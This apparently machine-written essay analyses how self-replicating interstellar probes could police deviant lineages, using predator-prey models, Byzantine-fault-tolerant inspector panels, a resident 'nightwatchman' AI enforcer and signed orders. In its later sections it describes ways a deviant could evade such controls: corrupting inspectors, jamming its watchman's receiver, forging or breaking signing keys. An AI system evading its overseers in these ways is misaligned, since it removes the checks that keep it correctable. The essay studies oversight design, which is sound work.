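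A fleet would face a serious problem whether attack or defence had the advantage. If defence is stronger, loyal systems are safe, but enforcers could only confine a deviant lineage, not remove it from systems it has had time to fortify. If attack is stronger, enforcers could destroy an established deviant, but the deviant could also destroy them, so each side would have a reason to strike first. Strong defence is better for a fleet that occupies most stars before anyone defects, while strong attack is more useful to one that discovers its defectors late.

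Where loyal probes have already settled, even a modest lead should be decisive. A commenter on *Hidden universal expansion* suggests that an expanding civilisation could secure each system with a few thousand tonnes of observatories and industry, just enough to win any race against later arrivals. Suppose a loyal probe has doubled its industry every year for ten years when a deviant lands with a seed the same size as the loyal probe's original one. The loyal industry is then about 1,000 times larger. If the deviant's doubling time is 10 percent shorter, it needs 90 years to catch up. But about 49 years after the deviant lands, the loyal probe would have used up a planet the size of Mercury, and its industry would still be more than 20 times larger.

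That calculation assumes that the loyal probe is free to grow. A charter that required it to leave most of its system untouched would reduce its lead, unless the charter let it respond as soon as it detected an intruder. In Millidge's plan for defending a galaxy, fleets, lasers and sensors throughout the settled region would find and destroy enemy replicators as soon as they began to gather resources. Wiblin, who summarised the essay for 80,000 Hours in 2026, adds that the system would have to keep working almost perfectly under attack. Millidge assumes that each civilisation is unified and corrects its own errors, so the plan covers replicators from outside but not defenders that change sides.

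Empty systems are harder to protect than occupied ones. Ćirković uses them as an argument for peace, since an aggressor would sooner take empty systems than fight for occupied ones, and even a galaxy that was 99 percent settled would have a billion or more unoccupied stars. But a defecting lineage could also grow in those systems without resistance, which would make it harder for a fleet to contain.

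### Policing without a centre

Torres is right that no capital could run a galactic police force. Ćirković objects that Torres treats all distances alike. Delays within the Solar System last only minutes or hours. Delays between nearby stars last years or decades, which is similar to delays in ancient empires, especially if the people waiting live much longer than we do. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects that Torres fears.

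The comparison with ancient empires shows that a government can survive slow messages, but it is weaker evidence that one can stop a replicator. Rebels in a distant province could not double their numbers every month, and the empires did not rely on troops from the capital to secure their frontiers. A central authority could still write the charter and send out amendments at the speed of light, but it could not decide individual cases in time.

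Torres considers deterrence as an alternative to a central authority and rejects that too. With billions of species in the galaxy, a victim might not know whom to retaliate against. Enforcers would have less trouble identifying a probe that launched ships without a licence, since they could trace the ships back to its star. But the threat would be weaker, because a probe that cares only about the number of its descendants would lose little if enforcers destroyed its home factory fifteen years after it had launched a thousand ships.

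A fleet that relied on pursuit would also be especially prone to what Torres, following scholars of international relations, calls the security dilemma. Neighbours that don't fully trust each other may mistake each other's defences for preparations to attack. From 5 light-years away, an enforcer that keeps fast ships and a powerful launcher ready looks very much like a defector about to leave. Its neighbours could not tell the difference without inspecting it, and the charter would have to exempt enforcers from the launch limits it imposes on everyone else.

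Torres's robbery example also suggests a remedy, which is to station enforcers nearby, as cities do with their police. JordanStone requires that a system of government spread ahead of settlers, or at least with them, and Forethought would put a nightwatchman on every probe for the same reason.

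## What population models show about probes that destroy probes

Enforcers stationed near every possible defector would wear out and need replacing, perhaps for millions of years. They could get the material for replacements by breaking up the defectors they catch or by mining. Ecologists similarly distinguish predators that depend on one kind of prey from predators that have other food, and a few researchers have applied the ecologists' equations to probes.

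### The equations for hunters and hunted

The simplest model of predators and prey carries the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who arrived at it independently. As *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* recounts, Volterra wanted to explain records of fish catches at three Adriatic ports between 1903 and 1923. He pictured big and small fish colliding at random, like molecules in a gas, with some chance that the big one eats the small one. If x is the number of hunted and y the number of hunters, the equations are

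dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. In the first equation, αx is the growth rate of the hunted population without attacks, and βxy is the rate at which hunters destroy it. Doubling either population doubles the possible meetings, and so the kills. In the second equation, δxy is the rate at which new hunters are produced from what the hunters catch, and γy is the rate at which hunters die or break down.

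Neither population changes when x = γ/δ and y = α/β. From any other starting numbers, the two populations cycle. Hunters multiply while prey is plentiful, then run short of food and decline, and the prey recovers. Summers and Kreft (2022) note in *The role of mathematical modelling in understanding prokaryotic predation* that the size of the swings depends on the starting numbers, because nothing in the equations returns the populations to equilibrium.

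At the balance point, the number of hunted probes, γ/δ, depends only on the traits of the hunters. If the hunted probes reproduce faster, the number of hunters rises, but the average number of hunted probes over a cycle stays the same.

Researchers applied these equations to mutant probes that prey on the original design. They did not discuss policing, but the equations represent only which probes destroy which, so the same equations can also describe enforcers hunting a defecting lineage if the enforcers behave like predators.

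### Mutants that prey on other probes

In 2005, Chyba and Hand asked why evolving probes would not prey on one another as animals do. The resulting food chain would slow the probes' spread through the galaxy, which might help explain why nobody has seen any. Chyba and Hand also doubted that anyone could choose parameter values for a model of this process with much confidence. Wiley later responded to their idea of predatory mutants with a geometric argument.

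Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, first modelled hunter and hunted probes around a single star. He counted probes in thousands and time in millions of years, with α = 0.6, β = 1.333, δ = 1 and γ = 1. The populations started at 1,800 hunted and 1,000 hunters, and both cycled every 8.6 million years. With these numbers, the hunted swing between about 320 and 2,300, and the hunters between about 90 and 1,270. The balance point is 1,000 hunted and 450 hunters.

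Forgan then added a carrying capacity K, the largest number of hunted probes the star can support. The growth term becomes αx(1 − x/K), so growth slows as x approaches K. With K at 20,000, the swings died away and the populations settled at 1,000 hunted and about 430 hunters. Predation held the hunted to a twentieth of the carrying capacity without wiping them out.

The full model links 500 stars in a branching network with no loops. The stars are scattered through a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the galactic centre. Each star has its own pair of equations, with extra terms for probes arriving from neighbouring stars and leaving for them. More probes travel between stars that are closer together, and both populations start at one star and spread from there. Forgan ran the model with several settings.

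| Setting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Same rates everywhere, moderate migration | Every star cycled with a period of 9.17 million years, then settled |
| Migration a million times slower | 200 to 400 million years of irregular change, then much the same totals |
| Growth rate of the hunted differs between stars | Cycles continued, mostly with a period near 8.8 million years |
| Carrying capacity differs between stars | Fluctuations continued with no clear overall period |
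| Migration rate differs between stars | Hunters and hunted fell out of step at single stars, but not across the network |

Large numbers of hunted probes survived in every run. If all 500 stars were at the single-star equilibrium, there would be half a million of them. Forgan concluded that predation is "in effect not a solution at all" to the puzzle of the missing probes. Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* reaches the same view. It gives the period of the population cycles as 2π times the square root of the product of the two populations' characteristic times, a formula that is exact only for small swings in population. For Forgan's rates, these times are 1.67 million and 1 million years, so the formula gives a period of 8.1 million years, close to the 8.6 million in the simulation.

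### Enforcers that live off their targets

An enforcer like the NASA study's "universal destructor" could salvage parts from the deviants it dismantles. If enforcers build their replacements only from those parts, then with Forgan's numbers, they break down faster than they can replace themselves once there are fewer than 1,000 deviants at a star. Their population falls, and the deviants recover.

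Specialist predators generally have this weakness. Lou, Tao and Wang (2025) explain in *Effects and biological consequences of the predator-mediated apparent competition I* that a predator with only one prey species usually starves before it finds the last individual. Summers and Kreft report that, in the laboratory, single-celled predators feeding on one species of bacteria struggle to eliminate it, and that viruses and predatory bacteria also leave survivors. One early study estimated that the predatory bacterium it examined needed at least 700,000 prey cells per millilitre to sustain itself. Predators starving is only one explanation for the survivors, since some prey hide or become resistant.

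Better weapons would reduce the number of deviants only in proportion to the improvement. If enforcers destroyed deviants twice as fast and salvaged the same amount from each, β and δ would both double, and both populations would settle at about half their former size, with 500 deviants and about 220 enforcers. Lowering the balance to a single deviant would take a thousandfold improvement.

Real populations consist of whole probes, so chance could still eliminate the deviants. *Extinction in Lotka-Volterra model* (2009) shows that at a single isolated site, random fluctuations always wipe out one side eventually. If the enforcers died out first, the deviants would multiply freely. *Stochastic population dynamics in spatially extended predator-prey systems* (2017) reports that the average number of cycles before an extinction is proportional to S^(3/2)/L^(1/2), where S and L are typical sizes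 of the smaller and larger populations. For 450 enforcers and 1,000 deviants, this expression is about 300, so if the constant of proportionality is near 1, the average wait is about 2.6 billion years. A carrying capacity makes the wait longer, because in models that settle to a steady balance, the time to extinction rises exponentially with population size. Even if the deviants at one star died out, others could arrive from a neighboring star.

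Enforcers of this kind have one advantage. They can't overrun the galaxy by themselves, because their numbers fall when deviants become rare.

### Hunters that can also mine

A fox can't live on grass, but a probe that hunts other probes can presumably still mine an asteroid. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, the physicists Yifan Chen, Jiayi Ni and Yen Chin Ong make this their main objection to Forgan's model. Their own version has two new terms:

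dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here x is the number of original probes and y the number of predatory mutants. Ay is the mutants' growth from ambient resources, and Bx is the number of originals that turn into mutants. In the model, A must be greater than γ so that mutants can more than replace their losses without catching prey. The value of α must also be greater than B, since otherwise the originals would turn into mutants faster than they reproduced.

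The paper's main example uses α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01, in unspecified units of time. The populations can stand still at only two points. One is zero of each, which is unstable, so any small population of mutants grows away from it. The other is

x = (B − α)(A − γ) / (Bβ + δ(α − B)), y = (α − B)/β

With these values, y is 1.98 but x is about −7.1. A population can't be negative, so the two designs can't coexist in balance. The mutants keep multiplying whatever happens to the originals, which start to decline once there are more than 1.98 mutants. If there are 300 of each at the start, the originals soon vanish. The mutants go on growing at a rate that approaches A − γ = 0.75, compared with 1 for originals that aren't attacked. The result also holds without a steady flow of new mutants (B = 0).

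Chen, Ni and Ong conclude that predation explains the missing probes even less well than Forgan thought, since mutants would fill the galaxy as completely as the original probes. They use the same equations to advise against a shutdown code that ties foraging to self-recognition. Such a code makes it more likely that a single mutation will produce a predator that eats only the original design. In that case A is zero, and the mutants can no longer grow exponentially on their own. The populations cycle or settle at a balance, as they did in Forgan's model. Chen, Ni and Ong suggest that the best strategy is not to program any such code.

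However, the outcome the paper tries to avoid is better for founders who care about the charter. In one of its examples, A is zero and the mutants' death rate γ is 5,000, as might happen if a shutdown code partly worked, and the populations settle at about 47,600 originals and 2 mutants. With A at 0.95 and a death rate of only 0.2, no originals survive. The founders would still have good reason to keep foraging and self-recognition separate, because a fault that affects both could create the predator. They could attach the shutdown code to something else, such as the machinery for launching daughters.

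### Enforcers with supplies of their own

If the hunters are enforcers, the same equations look encouraging at first. The mutation term would turn deviants into enforcers, so B can be set to zero. While A is below γ, the deviants settle at x = (γ − A)/δ. With Forgan's single-star numbers, enforcers that mine nothing leave 1,000 deviants. Enforcers that replace 90 percent of their losses by mining leave 100, although their own number is hardly larger. Once mining covers all their losses, enforcers no longer decline as deviants become scarce, and a large enough force can eliminate the deviants.

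Biological pest control offers some evidence that a second food source can help predators control their target. Lou and colleagues describe an experiment in which releasing predatory mites alone failed to reduce the damaging Pacific spider mite, but releasing them with a second prey species, the Willamette mite, succeeded. In Lou and colleagues' model, a predator with two kinds of prey can drive one of them extinct if the predator's death rate is low. But in the simplest version, the prey that is easier to catch is always the one that dies out, so extra food does not guarantee that predators would eliminate deviant probes that are hard to catch.

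Enforcers don't have to sustain their own numbers if someone else keeps supplying new ones. Growers do this when they release parasitic wasps against crop pests, and *A data-driven stage-structured host-parasitoid model for optimizing Trichogramma interventions* (2026) notes that a constant rate of release keeps the wasps present even when the pest's eggs are extremely scarce. According to *Global stability and optimisation of a general impulsive biological control model* (2008), releases can drive any outbreak to zero if their average rate exceeds the largest value of m × f(x)/g(x), where f(x) is the growth of a pest population of size x, g(x) is the number of pests one predator kills per unit of time, and m is the predator's death rate.

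For Forgan's star, the threshold is 450 enforcers per million years, or one every 2,200 years. Each enforcer lasts a million years on average, so this rate maintains a population of 450. Almost exactly the same number coexisted with 1,000 deviants when the enforcers had to live off them. The two populations do equally well while deviants are common, but only the supplied one remains when deviants become rare.

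The calculation assumes an enforcer can handle any number of targets at once. More realistically, each kill takes time, so a large outbreak could overwhelm the garrison. If an enforcer's chance of destroying any particular deviant halves when there are 5,000 deviants, a garrison of 450 can still stop a small outbreak, but it takes about 700 enforcers to be sure of stopping an outbreak of any size. For garrisons between those two sizes, the result can depend on how many deviants there are when the enforcers start work.

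New deviants will also keep appearing, possibly among the enforcers themselves. If one enforcer in a thousand turned deviant every million years, a garrison of 500 would face an average of 7.5 deviants at any time, including the descendants of earlier ones, while a garrison of 900 would face 1.5. A garrison well above the threshold faces disproportionately few deviants because it destroys each new lineage before it has grown much.

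Enforcers that mine for themselves create a different problem. In Chen, Ni and Ong's equations, they keep multiplying after the last deviant is gone, so a fleet that started with a few runaway replicators ends up with many armed ones. *Additional food causes predator "explosion"* (2022) finds the same flaw in models of pest control. Enough extra food lets the predators wipe out the pest, but the predator population then grows without limit from any starting point. If the model includes competition among the predators, the pest can die out while the predators settle at a finite number.

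For probes, the equivalent would be a ceiling on the number of enforcers at each star. With Forgan's rates, the deviants would survive unless the ceiling were above 450. But the ceiling would itself be a rule about replication, and an enforcer that exceeded it would leave more descendants than one that kept to it. Enforcers would not have this advantage if they could not copy themselves and a separate factory built them at a fixed rate, though whoever controlled the factory would then control the enforcers.

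### Random encounters and invented rates

These numbers do not predict how many enforcers a real fleet would need. Forgan's deviants take 1.16 million years to double, while a factory like Freitas's builds a daughter in 500 years. If all four rates were about 2,300 times higher, so that deviants doubled every 500 years, the 8.6-million-year cycle would last 3,700 years. If only the deviants multiplied that much faster, a garrison would need about a million enforcers instead of 450.

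Forgan's value of β also implies that an enforcer alone in a star system with one deviant would take an average of 750 million years to destroy it. Predator and prey probes meet only by chance in these models, like the fish in Volterra's. An enforcer with telescopes would look for its target, and could call for help or wait where the deviant had to refuel. The deviant could hide or attack first. Neither side improves over time in the models, though Ellery warns in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that without accurate copying, predator and prey probes would enter an evolutionary arms race.

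The models also have only two populations, so there are no loyal probes for an enforcer to destroy by mistake. They therefore leave out the false alarms that a permanent garrison would keep raising long after the last deviant was gone. Forgan's hunters move from star to star in proportion to their numbers, so nobody decides where to station them.

The threshold does not depend on his choice of rates. Deviants decline when enforcers destroy each one, on average, sooner than it can replace itself. If deviants double every 500 years, and an enforcer takes an average of 500 years to find and destroy a given deviant, the required number of enforcers is 0.69. A single enforcer would be enough for a small outbreak, as long as it was already in the system and stayed in working order.

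## Placing inspectors in every star system beforehand

If an enforcer is already in the system, the distance in the pursuit formula shrinks from light-years to the width of a planetary system, where light takes about four hours to travel from the star to an orbit like Neptune's. The enforcer doesn't need a faster ship than the deviant's, because it can act while that ship is still under construction. Machines that double every year grow 33,000-fold before enforcers arrive from the next star, but only 6 percent in the month that a local enforcer might take.

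Placing inspectors in advance also settles who is responsible for acting. Forethought points out that punishing a distant aggressor is difficult and takes a lot of resources, so each neighbour would prefer to stay out of the conflict and strengthen its own defences.

A fleet could station its inspectors in four ways. Parent and daughter probes could check each other in the factory, sibling probes could form a panel, probes from neighbouring systems could visit, or every probe could carry its own enforcer.

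### Factory checks and visits

Inspecting a probe takes the least effort while its parent is building it. The parent can reach every part, the daughter can't resist, and correcting a fault means scrapping a component instead of a ship. The daughter can inspect the parent in return before it leaves. But the two are closely related, and a corrupted parent can make a daughter that reports both of them clean. If they disagree, no third party can determine which one is at fault. The check also happens only once, so it can't catch a controller whose goals change 300 years after landing.

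A visitor from another star is more likely to belong to a different lineage, and it brings instruments that the host's parent did not make. However, it can miss what happens between visits. If a deviant needs 500 years to prepare an unlicensed launch and starts at a random moment, inspectors visiting every 500 years would always find the work in progress, but inspectors visiting every 1,000 years would find it half the time. If the deviant needed 20 years, inspectors visiting every 1,000 years would find it 2 percent of the time.

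Frequent visits take a lot of time and fuel. At half the speed of light, an inspector could fly between ten systems 5 light-years apart in a century, if it never stopped to refuel. Freitas's probe burns about ten million tonnes of fuel to reach an eighth of the speed of light. The resident probes would detect the inspector five years before it arrived, and it would bring no industry to a system where they might have had millennia to build one. Visits are therefore more useful for auditing a guard already stationed there than for replacing it.

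### Panels of siblings

Several sister probes could inspect one another before they part, or one probe could carry several small inspectors that vote on what it may do. The second option would take much less time. At Freitas's rate of one probe every 500 years, the first of four sister probes would wait 1,500 years for the last, and the first of seven would wait 3,000.

A panel has to reach a common decision even if some members are faulty, and a faulty member might tell one colleague that a launch is lawful and another that it isn't. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease (1982) analysed this situation in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can also message one another. Some of these generals are traitors, possibly including the commander. A method works if all loyal lieutenants follow the same order, which must be the commander's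 if the commander is loyal.

Three generals cannot reliably agree on an order if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which because he receives the same messages in both cases. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that without signatures, n members can tolerate m traitors only if n is greater than 3m, so more than two thirds of the members must be loyal.

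Four members can tolerate one traitor if they add a second round of messages. One member inspects a ship and reports to the other three. Each of them tells the other two what it heard, then adopts the majority view among the three reports it holds. If the inspecting member is sound and one colleague lies, the other two each hold two true reports and one false one, so they adopt the true view. If the inspecting member is the traitor, the other three relay its reports honestly, so they all hold the same set and reach the same decision. The exchange takes nine messages.

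A panel of seven can tolerate two traitors, but it needs a third round, in which members pass on what their colleagues reported hearing. The three rounds take 156 messages in total. A panel of six could not tolerate two traitors, because more than two thirds of the members must be sound, and four out of six is exactly two thirds. Three rounds would take hours within one star system, but 15 years if the members were 5 light-years apart.

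The limit is looser if members sign their reports and relay the signed originals, because no member can then misquote another, and the others can identify any member that signs contradictory reports. The sound members can then agree on who said what, however many traitors there are. But signed reports can still be false, so a panel that decides by majority vote still needs a sound majority. The table includes only cases with at least two sound members remaining.

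| Size of panel | Traitors tolerated without signatures | With signatures, to agree on who said what | With signatures, to get a majority verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

These limits apply to the number of faulty members, so the benefit of a larger panel depends on whether faults arise independently. If each member has an independent 1 percent chance of being faulty, a panel of four without signatures has too many faulty members about once in 1,700 cases, and a panel of seven about once in 29,000. If one parent in 1,000 also builds the same fault into all its daughters, the risk rises to about one in 630 for the panel of four and one in 970 for the panel of seven, and adding more sisters cannot bring it below one in 1,000.

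Seven sister inspectors with the same corrupted charter would notice nothing wrong. They would all agree, because the Byzantine generals method guarantees agreement but not correctness. To survive one bad lineage, a panel of seven should take no more than two members from any lineage, so it needs at least four lineages. To survive any two bad lineages, it needs seven. A young colony has only one lineage, unless its parent's neighbours contributed inspectors before the launch.

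### A nightwatchman in every system

An enforcer that stays in a star system avoids the gaps between visits, and it could itself be a panel. The fullest version of this idea is the nightwatchman, which Forethought proposed on 26 August 2026. It is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects its citizens and their property and enforces their contracts.

The nightwatchman would be strong enough to defeat any challenge within its system. To stay that strong, it might have to oversee the growth of industry and the creation of new superintelligent AIs, each of which would have to share its aims or be unable to interfere with it. It would have to grow with any colony in its system or limit the colony's growth. If it started out 1,000 times stronger than a colony whose strength doubled every year, and then stopped growing, the colony would catch up in ten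 years.

Since no ship could leave without a copy of the nightwatchman, every new system would have a guard from the day a probe arrived. Defectors would then lose the advantage of an open frontier, as long as the copies were sound. Forethought acknowledges that the rule is stricter than necessary, since slow ships and ships without replicating machinery pose no threat. But the nightwatchmen must be ready before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for territory, because a rogue system might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrived later.

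The nightwatchman could also take on optional duties, such as collecting taxes for public goods or enforcing contracts between distant parties. Someone on Earth could pay for work in the Andromeda galaxy and rely on the nightwatchman there to make sure it was done, instead of waiting more than two million years to learn whether the other side had cheated.

How reliable the nightwatchmen must be depends on the danger. To meet Forethought's limit of well below one expected failure in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the chance of ever failing in any one system must be well below one in 100 billion. Guarding against unlicensed launches requires less reliability than this, because neighbouring nightwatchmen could still contain a lineage that escaped. The limit is appropriate for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a different state that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding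 at the speed of light. Damon Binder, whom Forethought's essay cites, puts the chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately at about 25 percent.

Nobody can build anything that reliable today. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software might eventually make it possible. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, but it would not catch a badly written rule in the specification itself.

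The plan risks locking in bad rules and exposing every system to the same bug. It would also require extensive surveillance, possibly of every large industrial facility. Forethought accepts that this might make the future less valuable for people who care about privacy or self-determination. The surveillance could be lighter where less harm is at stake, as with a few unpaid taxes. It could also end once the settled galaxies had drifted out of contact. On some plausible cosmological theories, most lives would come after that, so only a small fraction of people would live under a nightwatchman. The founders would have to build in the expiry from the start, because a shutdown order could not travel between galaxies that had lost contact.

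Forethought would not give this power to any present government, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits, and it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees of such a narrow remit. This condition is reasonable because an enforcer that could stop any colony could also rule it, and if someone corrupted the enforcer, no stronger power would be nearby to correct it.

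| Arrangement | When it checks | Independence from the suspect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and daughter | Once, before launch | Very low | Both have the same fault |
| Sibling panel | Before the siblings part, or constantly if they share a ship | Low, unless other lineages contribute | Unanimous error |
| Visits from neighbours | Every few decades or centuries | Higher | The deviant acts between visits |
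| Resident enforcer | Constantly | Low if the parent's factory built it | Nobody nearby can overrule it |

A fleet could combine all four. Parents would check daughters in the factory, each ship would carry a resident panel from several lineages, and occasional visitors would audit the panel.

### Where the idea came from

Forethought took the nightwatchman from a passing suggestion in the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, though the idea is older. *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, appeared in July 2026 and recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement proposes that every colonising probe carry a nightwatchman to stop its colony from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought's essay widened the job from protecting property to preventing cosmic disasters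 and astronomical suffering. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project kept space out of the main text because it feared that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

Forethought also credits earlier thinking at the Future of Humanity Institute and a comment by Avi Parrack, who imagined enforcers that were highly intelligent but provably restrained. A separate essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, applies the idea to Earth. Its night watchman would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences. It would also stop any country from sending probes to claim part of the universe prematurely. The writer later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering a very similar idea in 2022, under nearly the same name.

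That essay suggests dividing the watchman into three systems. One would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the watchman's authority, and a third would carry it out. Alternatively, American and Chinese watchmen could oversee each other's side, though the essay leaves open how they would settle disagreements. Two watchmen who disagree can't settle the matter by majority vote, and without signed messages, a group needs at least four members to reach agreement reliably when one of them may lie. One reader objected that a global monopoly on force comes alarmingly close to authoritarianism, and preferred to develop defensive technologies.

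Much of the published criticism of the supplement is about who should own the galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that if people can sell their claims to cosmic resources, the distribution of wealth when superintelligence arrives will become permanent. A nightwatchman that protected property perfectly would protect that distribution too. The essay proposes banning such sales, or allocating only the first 1,000 light-years now and each shell beyond that through a later process. A reader replied that people might clone themselves to claim larger shares. Rules that give each probe an equal share or vote would similarly reward the fastest replicators.

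The founders might also have to launch nightwatchmen before finishing the rules, because some terms could be hard to define. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader pointed out that, according to the supplement, advanced AI might have to reflect at length to define torture and slavery precisely. One of the scenario's authors replied that AIs might be good enough at philosophy to do this, but agreed that making them so could be very difficult.

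One reader of the nightwatchman essay suggested increasing people's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system, to find out what goes wrong before the distances become large. The founders could test their enforcers in the same way, while the enforcers are still close enough to correct within hours.

### Rules that arrive a thousand years late

An enforcer 1,000 light-years from the authority that writes the rules follows a version at least 1,000 years old. If it asks what a rule means, the answer takes 2,000 years to arrive. Forethought suggests that a universal vote might add a new prohibition, but in a settled region 1,000 light-years in radius, it would take 3,000 years to send out the question, collect the votes and announce the result.

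Kevin Kohler, whom the essay cites, notes that past empires held together despite communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to a star 5 light-years away takes 20 times as long, so Ćirković's comparison with ancient empires looks optimistic even for nearby stars.

Faster ships don't solve this. A probe that flies 1,000 light-years at 99 percent of the speed of light arrives after 1,010 years, having aged only 142. By then it has received only the messages sent in the first ten years after its launch. A writer for Centauri Dreams postulated in 2016 that travel at such speeds is incompatible with galaxy-wide civilisations interacting in a stable equilibrium. Enforcers need much less interaction than that, as long as they can authenticate the rules they receive and work out which version applied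 to whom.

The founders can reduce the number of updates by deciding more in advance. Forethought expects people to know which cosmic disasters are physically possible before leaving the solar system, so warnings about new ones should rarely be necessary. Some changes can also follow a timetable. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* reports that the *AI 2040* supplement floats releasing 10 percent of cosmic resources now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium. A nightwatchman could apply those dates without hearing from anyone, but it could not know in advance who would win a future competition for a shell of stars.

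Forged orders are an old problem. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that ancient Israelite communities relied on messengers for news such as the sighting of the new moon in Jerusalem. According to the Mishnah, the court first announced the new moon with signal fires, but switched to messengers after rivals lit false fires.

Enforcers would use digital signatures to verify orders. The authority signs each order with a secret key, and every enforcer carries a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. Each order also needs a number and a date so that enforcers can reject a genuine order that someone rebroadcasts after the authority has repealed it.

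If a thief steals the secret key and broadcasts a forged order, the authority can broadcast a cancellation. If the cancellation leaves from the same place 30 years later, it reaches every star 30 years after the order, because both signals travel at the same speed. An enforcer that waits 100 years before obeying an order will therefore receive the cancellation in time, whether it is 5 light-years away or 5,000. If the thief transmits from somewhere else, the gap can grow by at most the time light takes to travel between the two transmitters.

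The 100-year wait would also delay genuine warnings. The fleet could apply it to orders that loosen the rules but exempt orders that temporarily halt launches, since a forged halt would do little lasting harm. The wait doesn't help if a colony breaks the signature scheme itself, which a colony with centuries of its own mathematical research might do while a better scheme was still on its way from the centre.

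A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer still deserves to be obeyed. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes requiring a consensus of the world's major powers for any amendment, but not naming those powers, because the important ones might be different in 100 years. An authority can transfer its powers by signing a successor's key, but an enforcer 1,000 light-years away cannot tell whether someone forced the authority to sign.

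Blocking orders may be easier than forging them. A colony that doesn't want a new rule could jam its nightwatchman's receiver. If the authority sends a numbered bulletin every year, even when nothing has changed, the nightwatchman will notice when one is missing. It could then suspend launches and ask neighbouring systems for copies. This would remove the incentive to jam, but a disaster that stopped the bulletins would eventually halt launches everywhere, so the suspension needs a time limit.

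Even without forgery or jamming, a correctly updated probe can look deviant to a neighbour that missed the update. Suppose the authority raises the launch limit from two daughters to three, and a probe 1,000 light-years away starts to build a third ship when the order arrives. A neighbour 5 light-years further on, whose receiver is broken when the order reaches it, sees only a probe exceeding its limit.

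The probe can clear itself by forwarding the signed order, because its neighbour can check the signature without trusting the probe. This takes ten years if the neighbour has to request the order, but no request is needed if every probe regularly rebroadcasts its latest rules.

Enforcers also need an archive of old rules to judge past conduct. If a probe at distance r from the authority launched a ship at time t, the rules that applied were those the authority had in force at time t − r/c, where c is the speed of light.

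An archive doesn't help if the authority splits and each side signs its own amendments. Enforcers in different regions could then hold contradictory rules with valid signatures. Requiring several signatures could prevent this, by the same arithmetic as in the generals problem. Suppose seven holders each have a key and an amendment needs five signatures. Any two groups of five would share at least three members. If no more than two holders are faulty, at least one of those three would be sound and would refuse to sign both amendments. The holders could live at different stars a few light-years apart, so that a single disaster or coup wouldn't affect them all. Collecting their signatures would take perhaps a few decades, a small addition to a delay of 1,000 years.

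## Whether lineages that enforce can outlast lineages that do not

Enforcement requires a resident panel, an archive of old rules and a receiver that never misses a bulletin, all of which use metal, energy and time that a probe could use to build daughters. If a probe builds 1 percent fewer daughters as a result, a neighbour that does not enforce gains that much on it in every generation. The neighbour's descendants would outnumber those of a million enforcing probes long before the fleet had filled the galaxy.

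The shirker may keep every rule about launches and surveys but leave the inspecting to others, which makes it a second-order free rider. Unlike an ordinary free rider, which benefits from cooperation without cooperating, it cooperates but doesn't help to punish those that don't. Frank (2003) explains in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the burden of policing falls on the individuals that do it, while every cooperator in the group shares the benefit.

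### A neighbourhood of ten probes

Suppose ten probes occupy neighbouring stars, and each builds an average of 2 daughters if nobody enforces the charter. A probe that enforces it gives up 0.02 daughters. Its work prevents the loss of 0.1 daughters, spread equally over all ten probes, so each gains 0.01.

| What the other nine do | Daughters if the tenth enforces | Daughters if the tenth shirks |
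|---|---|---|
| None enforce | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| All enforce | 2.08 | 2.09 |

In a group of ten probes, each probe leaves 0.01 more daughters if it shirks enforcement, whatever the others do. But each probe leaves 2.08 daughters when all ten enforce, compared with 2.00 when all ten shirk.

The result could change if inspection reduced an enforcer's output by only 0.005 daughters, because the enforcer would then gain more from its own work than it lost. A neighbouring shirker would still do slightly better, but neighbourhoods with more enforcers would outgrow those with fewer, and enforcement could spread if probes mixed widely enough between them.

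Enforcement can also spread if its benefits go to relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, which Châline (2004) sets out in *Reproductive conflict in the honey bee*, selection favours an act if rb > c, where b is the benefit to others, c is the actor's net loss and r is their relatedness. Here the enforcer loses 0.01 and the other nine gain 0.09 between them, so r must exceed one ninth. Sister probes with identical programs easily meet this condition. But the relatedness that matters is in the disposition to enforce, so a sister that has lost it does not count as a relative, however much else it shares. And if every nearby star is taken, the relatives' extra daughters only displace one another.

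A third possibility is to punish shirkers. If the charter requires inspection, a lineage with an inherited tendency to skip it already meets the definition of a defector. A shirker among nine enforcers leaves 0.02 more daughters than each of them does. If a proven shirker loses one daughter through suspension, enforcers need to catch only a little over 2 percent of shirkers in each generation to cancel that advantage. But probes have to look for the shirkers, and a probe might do its ordinary inspections and skip this additional duty. Once nearly all probes comply, punishing shirkers takes almost no resources, but looking for them still takes some.

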